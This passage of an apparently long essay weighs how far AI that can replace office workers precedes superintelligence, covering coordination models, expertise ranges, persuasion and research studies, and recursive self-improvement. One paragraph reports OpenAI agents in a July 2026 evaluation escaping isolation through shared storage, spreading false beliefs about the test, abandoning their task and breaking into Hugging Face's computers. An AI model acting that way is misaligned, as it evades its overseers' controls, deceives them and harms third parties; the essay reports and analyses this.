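The worker threshold doesn't fit neatly into the table. The minimal AGI in the example could not replace a coder, because it only matches the average person's overall competence. That average is only about 1.7 because most people in the example are bad at one of the two skills. An AI that could replace both coders and writers would have to score 9 at both skills, which would put it on the border of supercompetence. This is partly because one model has to cover every job, as in the weakest-skill argument, and partly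 because all the coders in the example are equally good. In a real profession, an AI can match the median member and still be far below the best.

The example also overstates this all-round AI's advantage. Its competence is 9 and the mixed human firm's is 5, because the model averages the coders' bad writing into the firm's score. A real firm would give the coding to the coders and the writing to the writers, so it should do about as well as the same number of AI copies divided between the two tasks.

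The threshold at y = 1 is sharp for the size of firms but much less so for what they can produce. For 3 million copies with a competence of 1, the formula gives:

| Coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker at the best size | Output per worker if all 3 million form one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (human average) | 7 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
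| 1.01 | Unlimited | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 1.10 | Unlimited | 26 | 26 |

When coordination rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the best team size jumps from 174 to as many copies as exist, but output per worker rises by only about a quarter. So AI that had just crossed the coordination threshold might transform the structure of an industry without gaining many new abilities. At 1.10, the fleet would produce about nine times as much as it would in human-style teams of seven, but this would still be more of the same product. The model doesn't represent problems that a million workers can solve and seven can't solve at all, which are the kind a collective superintelligence would have to solve.

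In a very large firm, total output grows roughly as m^y, so y plays the same role as the exponent a in the earlier rule for duplicated effort.

### When teams of agents beat a single agent

There are good reasons to expect copies of an AI to coordinate better than people, because they understand things in the same way, have no careers to protect, and can give each other a complete codebase or context instead of a summary. Experiments so far don't show much of this advantage. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks across several benchmarks. The causes included agents working at cross purposes, losing context in handovers and failing to check results properly. But these failure rates don't show whether a single agent would have done better.

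Also in 2025, Kim and colleagues found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. The drop makes sense because sequential tasks are hard to divide, so extra agents mostly add handovers. Groups without coordination also amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times. Teams should do better on work with independent parts and a reliable check, like the 1,448 files of the Bun port.

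Toby Ord found that adding agents helps in some cases, but with diminishing returns. The gain was roughly half that of letting a single agent reason for longer. An AI company trying to solve a hard problem may therefore do better to use its computing power for longer reasoning than for more agents, at least until longer reasoning stops helping.

In the largest example, which was not a controlled experiment, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work for 88 hours on an open mathematical problem, Infobae reports. That is about 440 years of full-time work. Noam Brown said afterwards that he wouldn't give the number of agents even 10% of the credit. When OpenAI trains agents to work in groups, they tend to end up working separately instead of dividing up the problem.

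In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents coordinated when nobody wanted them to. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents helped break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of alignment, since the agents spread false beliefs about the test and didn't do their assigned task. Infobae's columnist takes it as a sign that agents can already divide up work when they quickly see whether an action has succeeded. Both interpretations seem right. Hundreds of agents can cooperate on a common aim, but an employer also needs them to pursue the aim it set.

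Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute built a marketplace in which AI agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. The institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* presents the marketplace as support for the idea that better rules can make a group of agents more capable without stronger individual models. If so, a company could improve coordination among its AI workers long before or long after its model became able to replace white-collar workers.

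### What an ordinary worker doesn't need

An AI can replace the payroll manager if it learns her firm's payroll as well as she did. It doesn't have to pool its lessons with a thousand other copies, and her employer might prefer a product that never does. It also has to work with colleagues about as well as she did, which in the model means a coordination score of around 0.78. Even the human coordinators score 0.97, so an AI could replace all of them and still fall short of the level at which growth makes a firm more productive without limit.

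An AI that could merge what its copies learned might also get better at coordination, because 3 million copies would produce a great many handovers to learn from. But merging would make the copies more alike, and more likely to share the same blind spots. Millidge's specialised agents would keep some of the differences that make a mosaic useful, but they would have to pass work to each other, as people do, and so would again depend on coordinating well.

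## From the average professional to the best expert

A firm gains little from having the best payroll manager in the country instead of a competent one. In science, law and strategy, however, a few of the best people may do much of the most important work. If AI can do the ordinary jobs in these fields long before it can match the best people, it will reach the worker threshold long before superintelligence. This is the main argument for treating the two thresholds as distinct.

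*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, cites some evidence on how much the best people matter. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley found that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. If a laboratory had nine researchers who each wrote one paper a year and one who wrote ten, an AI that could replace only the nine would fill 90% of the jobs but write 47% of the papers.

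More copies of the AI could make up for the missing papers, but not for ideas that only the tenth researcher would have had. Extra copies help even less in a trial, because only one barrister at a time can question a witness, and the other side may have hired a better one.

### Ability and standing

Clients pay experts partly for ability, which includes tacit knowledge, judgement about hard cases and a sense of which problem to work on. They also pay for standing, which means accountability, a reputation to lose, or legal authority. For example, an auditor signs the accounts, and a surgeon can lose her licence. An AI that knew the law better than any judge still couldn't sentence anyone until a legislature allowed it.

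Only ability bears on whether an AI is superintelligent. Standing could stay valuable long after AI had surpassed every human expert, so high fees for senior lawyers wouldn't show that AI was still worse at law. To separate standing from ability, one could give a client two legal opinions, one by a senior lawyer and one by an AI, without saying who wrote which. If she prefers the lawyer's, he has more ability. If she prefers it only after learning that he wrote it, she is paying for his standing. But standing can also improve the work itself. A patient may tell a doctor she trusts something she wouldn't tell a machine, which may help the doctor make a better diagnosis.

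### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, has argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. On a scale from a mouse to minds far above ours, he places the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point. If so, AI would pass quickly from one to the other. A common argument for this view is that all human brains have nearly the same design. AI Impacts replies that runners' bodies also have nearly the same design, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

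*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the median practitioner is often close to a beginner. It says this matters because a wider human range gives people more time between AI that is useful enough to affect the economy and AI that is capable enough to be extremely dangerous.

Chess shows how wide the range can be, because its Elo ratings put everybody on one scale. If a player is rated D points below the opponent, the player's expected score is

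E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner has a rating of about 800 and an average player about 1500. The beginner would score about 1.7% against the average player. A world champion rated 2800 is 1,300 points above the average player, who would have an expected score of 0.0006, or one point in about 1,800 games.

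Chess programs took a long time to cross this range. One of the first complete programs played at a rating of about 800 in 1957, and in 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human before or since. The gain averaged about 43 points a year. At that rate, a program as good as the average player would have come about 30 years before one better than the champion.

But the worker threshold requires an AI to match people who do the job, and average chess players aren't paid to play. Professional level is a rating of roughly 2200, which a program improving at a steady rate would have passed about 16 years before 2006. That interval is still long, but only about half as long as the one that starts from the average player.

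In Go, AI crossed the last part of the human range much faster than the rest. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that AI took over 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that AI went from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the world's best players in about six months. If the threshold for replacing workers had been the ability to do a median Go professional's job, it would have been very hard to act between AI reaching that threshold and beating one of the best players.

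AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives a less certain end date for the crossing. The program Chinook won the world title in 1994, but only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, was too ill to continue after six draws. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) reports that AI took about two decades to reach a high professional level at the video game.

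The case closest to professional work is the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors identify from images. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, automated systems took about ten years to go from just below expert level to expert level. Systems that sort photographs into categories took only three years to go from untrained to trained human level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). However, the untrained level came from five volunteers, and the trained level was the score of one person who had practised. If photograph sorting were a profession, its best members might score much higher.

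More recent crossings have been faster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the example of GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. On tests where AI has crossed an expert baseline, it has repeatedly gone from well below the baseline to above it in one or two years.

| Field | Range that AI crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best human | 49 years (1957–2006) |
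| Draughts | Beginner to about the best human | About 38 years (1956–1994) |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best human | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Sorting photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years (2012–2015) |
| GPQA science questions | Well below experts to above them | About a year (from late 2023) |

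The recent cases may make AI's progress look faster than it is, because they leave out the fields in which AI hasn't matched the experts yet. The GPQA baseline of 65% was also the experts' average score, so a score of 70% doesn't necessarily mean that a model has passed the best of them.

Even so, AI should go from professional to best in less than the 16 years chess programs took, because AI developers now increase their resources much faster than chess programmers could. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that effective compute, which also counts larger investments and more efficient algorithms, now grows about tenfold a year. If chess programs had improved only because computers got cheaper, their 16 years of progress would have required about 660 times more computing power. At tenfold a year, effective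 compute grows that much in less than three years. Matching the progress in chess would take longer than that, since better programming also contributed to it.

### Learning from people and learning from results

How capable AI becomes also depends on what it learns from. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so a model that learned only from lawyers' writing would tend to write what lawyers write. It could still be better than most of them, because the lawyers' errors partly cancel out. If three lawyers each answer 80% of questions correctly and make independent errors, the majority is right 90% of the time. But clients want the best lawyer for questions so hard that each of the three has only a 30% chance of being right, and on those the majority is right just 22% of the time.

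A developer could train the model to imitate only the best lawyer, but her documents contain her conclusions and not everything that led to them. Nobody has written the documents that an even better lawyer would produce. So learning by imitation may well slow near expert level.

Genewein and colleagues describe a more radical version of this worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model, lacking calculus and a concept of gravitation, would reason its way to general relativity. This is an intuition, not an experimental result. If the intuition is right, AI trained mainly on human concepts might work with them faster than any person and still rarely invent new ones. Genewein and colleagues add that many copies working together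 might get past the barrier even if no single copy could.

An AI can go beyond its teachers if it learns from results instead. It makes many attempts, a program marks the ones that succeed, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The AI then moves on to harder problems. Nobody has to know how to solve a problem, as long as the program can recognise a solution. A later version of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Grace reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the top-ranked human, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. In mathematics, the program Lean can check whether a proof is correct, just as the rules of Go determine who won a game.

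Much of what top experts do has no such check. A company may learn only after five years whether its legal strategy worked, and it never learns how the alternative would have gone. Developers can ask experts to grade the AI's advice instead, but this helps only while the experts can tell which advice is better. They may be able to judge advice somewhat better than their own, since it is often easier to recognise a good argument than to come up with one. Beyond that level, their grades give the AI no further guidance. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of good feedback at superhuman levels as one of the main possible obstacles to superintelligence.

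These differences make it unlikely that AI will pass the best experts in all fields at about the same time. The step from ordinary professional to best expert could be short in programming and mathematics, but much longer in fields where feedback is slow or depends on opinion.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who were unusually good at persuasion. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. An AI or a person then tried to persuade them by text chat, and they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

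The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Many later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. A separate experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

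| Persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, no human persuader beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain. The human range was also narrow. Even after coaching, the debaters were only about twice as persuasive as random members of the public, and the AI's lead over them was nearly as large as their lead over the public. When the human range is this narrow, AI could go from the level of an ordinary person to better than the best in one or two model generations, as Yudkowsky's picture suggests.

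The AI won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached elite debaters fell to zero. The AI's advantage resembles Bostrom's speed superintelligence, confined to one skill. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

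In the last experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassing firm had raised money for this charity for seven years, so the experiment compares the AI fairly directly with professionals at their own job. But canvassers normally talk to people, while everyone here had to type, and the participants had agreed to take part in an online study. Neither effect on donations was detectable about four and a half months later. Effects on political attitudes had also shrunk a lot after five to ten months, to 1.9 points for the AI and 0.4 for people.

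### Research

AI did much worse at open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was designed for. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't find the answers online. It had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

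Both graders rejected the two papers, one of which got 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, including reading the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors.

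The agents lacked judgement about what to do next. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up when the first results were poor. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers identified many of the faults the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers were over the conference's page limit.

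An AI like this could take over much of a research engineer's work without being able to replace the scientist who decides what the engineer builds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) had already warned of a gap between expert-level test scores and expert-level usefulness in real research, where people choose between directions and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures occurred, so they don't seem to be peculiar to one model. But the study had no human comparison. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and an ordinary researcher's paper might have been rejected too if they'd had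 only six days to write it. The results show that the agents' papers were well below the standard of a good paper, but not how the agents compare with the median researcher. Developers have released stronger models since.

If the AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, a developer could train agents by rewarding work that the reviewers accept, and research would become more like Go. So far nobody knows whether they can. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both.

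### When the expert stops adding anything

An AI can beat the best expert and still do better with her help. A stricter test would compare the AI working alone with the AI and the expert working together. As long as the expert improves the result, she has some ability the AI lacks, so the AI has not fully surpassed human expertise.

Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The expert corrects a share *c* of its errors but also wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct answers. Together they are right in

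a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

of the cases. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she corrects half of its errors without spoiling any correct answers, they reach 95%, even if she would manage only 80% alone. But if she also overrules 10% of its correct answers, they fall to 86%, and the AI does better without her. To be of any use, she has to keep *w* below 5.6%. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, she has to keep it below about 0.5%.

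An expert who makes the AI's result worse may still know things the AI doesn't. She may not know when to trust her own judgment over the AI's. A fair test would give her time to learn where the AI tends to fail.

In chess, AI passed the best human player while people could still improve its play. In 2005, when the best programs were about as strong as the world champion, two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. As programs got stronger, people could add less, and today a person who overrules a leading program will usually make its play worse. The amateurs' success also shows that a person can help without being an expert at the task. They were good at managing the programs and deciding which one to believe, which another program might have learned to do.

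Evidence on present-day experts is limited because many comparisons use the wrong baseline. Genewein and colleagues cite 2026 work by Burtsev and colleagues to support the view that AI makes researchers in mathematics and physics more creative. But the test requires knowing how much people can improve the AI's work. The persuasion experiments had no condition in which a debater could edit the AI's replies before it sent them.

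Research and programming provide some indirect evidence. The original authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study could see what was wrong with the agents' papers, so their advice early in the project would probably have helped. But the agents already had similar criticism from AI reviewers and didn't make good use of it, so the experts might have had to make the decisions themselves. Sumner did something like this in the Bun port when he changed the agents' instructions. By this standard, AI had not yet surpassed expertise in programming in May 2026.

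In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) expects people to remain useful in this way. He advises researchers to develop agency, taste and judgement, which he thinks will complement AI, and he hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and machines. Kirgis and colleagues found failures of judgement that fit this view, but their study isn't independent support for it, because Narayanan co-wrote it. People also complemented machines in chess, but only for a while, which is a reason for caution.

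Genewein and colleagues rejected a similar test as a definition of superintelligence, partly because a very powerful AI would still need people's input to produce results they find useful and worthwhile, even if people could no longer add any cognitive work. An AI might design better houses than any architect, but it would still have to ask a family whether they want a garden or a garage. If the family's answer counted as a contribution, AI could never pass the test.

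Having the person state the goal in both conditions can avoid most of this problem. The family says what it wants, and then the AI designs one house alone and another with an architect. This is harder in research, where deciding what is worth doing is a large part of the expert's skill. A mathematician who tells the AI to work on prime numbers has given it a preference if she chose them because she finds them beautiful, but expertise if she chose them because she correctly suspects that a new method is about to work there.

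## Whether automated AI research would close the interval

AI research is white-collar work. Researchers read papers, write code, run experiments on remote computers and argue about the results, so an AI that could do most office jobs might well be able to do theirs. Its owner could then use many copies of it to build a better AI, which would do the research better still. If this went fast enough, superintelligence could arrive within months of AI that can replace white-collar workers.

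The mathematician I. J. Good argued similarly in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

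### A model of the feedback

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems expand the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems.

Suppose a company has automated all its AI research and has a fixed number of chips. Its software capability is the amount of AI work it can get out of those chips. When software capability doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

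For software capability to double once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, the two effects cancel out. If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and if r is below 1, each is slower. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4 months.

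| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 58 months | 18 years |
| 0.9 | 4.3 months | 8 months | 58 months |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 1.4 months | 25 months |
| 2.0 | 2.8 months | 5 days | 13 months |

With r = 1.2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 37 months, which can't happen in practice because software has some limit.

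Ten doublings multiply software capability by 1,024. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so AI developers already achieve a similar gain in about three years, partly by buying more chips. Ten doublings in 25 months would be faster than that, but hardly an explosion. The length of the first doubling matters as much as r does. If a huge new workforce cut it from four months to one, all the times in the table would shrink to a quarter. Ten doublings would take about six months with r = 1.2 and four and a half years with r = 0.7, though the first five would take only ten months even with r = 0.7. An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a short burst of very fast progress.

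### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for some time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if both triple every year, r is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, and researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If people count for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, research effort roughly triples each year.

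The estimates for software efficiency differ much more. One is that the efficiency of basic training improves 3-fold a year, another that the whole process improves 3.5-fold, and a third that it improves 10-fold. These imply an r of about 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress depends on scale, with gains of only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which imply an r of about 0.4 and 0.8. The table above shows how much depends on which estimate is right.

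In a 2025 paper, Eth and Davidson argued that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate. They relied heavily on earlier estimates from the history of AI software, in fields like computer vision. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* builds on their work with a simulation that draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range. In its runs, automation initially speeds up progress 2- to 32-fold, and software can become a million to 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches its limits. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that three years of AI progress would fit into one year or less, and about a 20% chance that ten years of progress would.

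These results depend on the ranges chosen for the simulation. The simulation also assumes a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at all, so it isn't separate evidence that it would.

### Computing power for experiments

The model above assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the number of chips in the model is fixed, which could severely limit their research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

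Suppose that doubling the workforce less than doubles research effort, multiplying it by 2^s with s less than 1, as happens when parallel copies duplicate work. Each doubling of software capability then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if r · s is greater than 1. If s is 0.5 and r is 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last, and ten doublings take nearly 12 years instead of 25 months.

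Nobody knows the value of s. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well extra labour can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would help the AI researchers get around the limit.

As its AI improved, the company would also earn more money and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop, slower than the one through software. It matters most when the software loop is weak. Suppose r is 0.7, s is 1, and the number of chips doubles every year. Without feedback, software capability would double 0.7 times a year. With feedback, each 1% of growth produces another 0.7%, which produces another 0.49%, and so on, multiplying growth by 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. Software capability eventually doubles every five months, and ten doublings take about four years instead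 of 18.

A feedback loop can therefore speed up progress a lot without being strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. If the company stopped buying chips, progress would slow down again.

### Research taste and delays

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI replaced much of a researcher's work but could not choose good questions. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research labour speeds up tenfold, and improving the AI at its 90% adds no more speed. That limit disappears once AI can also do the last 10%. If choosing good questions is the last skill AI acquires, the feedback may start late and then be very strong, because AI will already be far better than people at the other parts of research.

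An AI with mediocre taste could try to make up for it by testing more ideas. METR studied this in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that each 1% improvement took them roughly 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models with up to $10,000 to spend then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, and made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements.

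Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it may pick many apples in its first week and almost none in its second. A developer that used such an agent for the first time would see a burst of progress, but progress would then slow until someone built a more capable agent. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about algorithms. If training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, an infinite improvement in one only doubles overall efficiency.

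The time between a discovery and its use also matters. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the speed of the feedback depends partly on the delay before a more capable AI makes research more productive. If training and testing meant no doubling could take less than three months, ten doublings with r = 1.2 would take 32 months instead of 25. This limit would add little time at first, but more as the doublings got shorter.

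According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making future models more capable. Two weeks is a small part of a four-month doubling but about a third of a six-week one. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts.

### The Goodhart singularity

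Even very fast progress in AI research might not produce an AI that is good at everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data for practising most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks an isolated AI that improved itself against tests would appear to approach superintelligence when it was really learning to do well on the tests.

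Reed doesn't think more efficient learning would solve this, because the data for most tasks don't exist. The internet contains plenty of finished code, but for other kinds of work it has mostly descriptions, which is like having chess commentary without the games. AI companies currently fill such gaps one at a time. He cites Mechanize, a firm that builds training environments, where an engineer may spend a week fixing a single failure in a model.

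Simulated practice has a similar difficulty, since an AI can't easily tell whether it is improving at something it has never done. Reed points out that even in programming, where results are relatively easy to check, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody can calculate in advance what millions of customers will want, because many of them don't know yet.

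If Reed is right, AI would reach the worker threshold before superintelligence because it would have to do a great many ordinary jobs, and learn from them, before it could far exceed people at those jobs. The interval would then last at least as long as that work and learning took, however good AI was at AI research.

The argument is weaker against an AI that learns on the job as efficiently as a person. A new payroll manager has no large dataset on her firm either, and she becomes competent within a few months. Reed answers that researchers in a closed data centre couldn't develop such a learning method because they would lack varied, real problems to test it on. But AI companies have millions of customers, and they employ accountants, lawyers and salespeople whose jobs an experimental AI could try to learn. These would be much better tests than a benchmark, although they would fall far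 short of covering the whole economy.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for a version of Reed's view. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the feedback to continue, so AI research could accelerate while most other work stayed much the same.

### What the companies have measured

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research its own models do. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced this figure itself, using its models to make the ratings. The figure is also weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. If that 26% of the work took people no time and AI didn't help with the rest, research labour would be only about 1.35 times as productive.

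Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. The company said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this point, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July.

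OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This is the company's own assessment, and people still set the priorities. The agents needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. According to an OpenAI chart that Willison describes, the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This suggests that researchers found the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

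In his September essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam disputed that an acceleration was under way, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. People outside the companies had good reason to be sceptical then, because the main evidence for an acceleration came from models that only the companies could use.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on computing power and staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

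METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

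METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. New methods had produced accelerations before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

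Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

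Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the speed-up for researchers must nevertheless be large. She had no part in METR's assessment, although she works there. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. If algorithms speed up but the growth of training compute doesn't, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
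2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts this at between 4- and 9-fold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may need to be about tenfold.

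The result is close to the 12-fold figure from the polls, but it depends heavily on the second step. If labour mattered more than experiments, a smaller speed-up would be enough. The result also assumes that AI caused nearly all of the doubling. If Cotra is right, people's part of the research now takes a tenth or less of the time it used to, yet Anthropic still needs people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

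METR saw no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident, because it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it got more information. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish says that publishing that evidence would have helped other developers go faster.

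A doubling also has other possible explanations. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, mentions a one-time jump, companies optimising for the tests, and a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning. METR warned that the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Reed would predict a gain confined to tasks that are easy to verify. But the acceleration surprised some people who had thought carefully about the question. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold during the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

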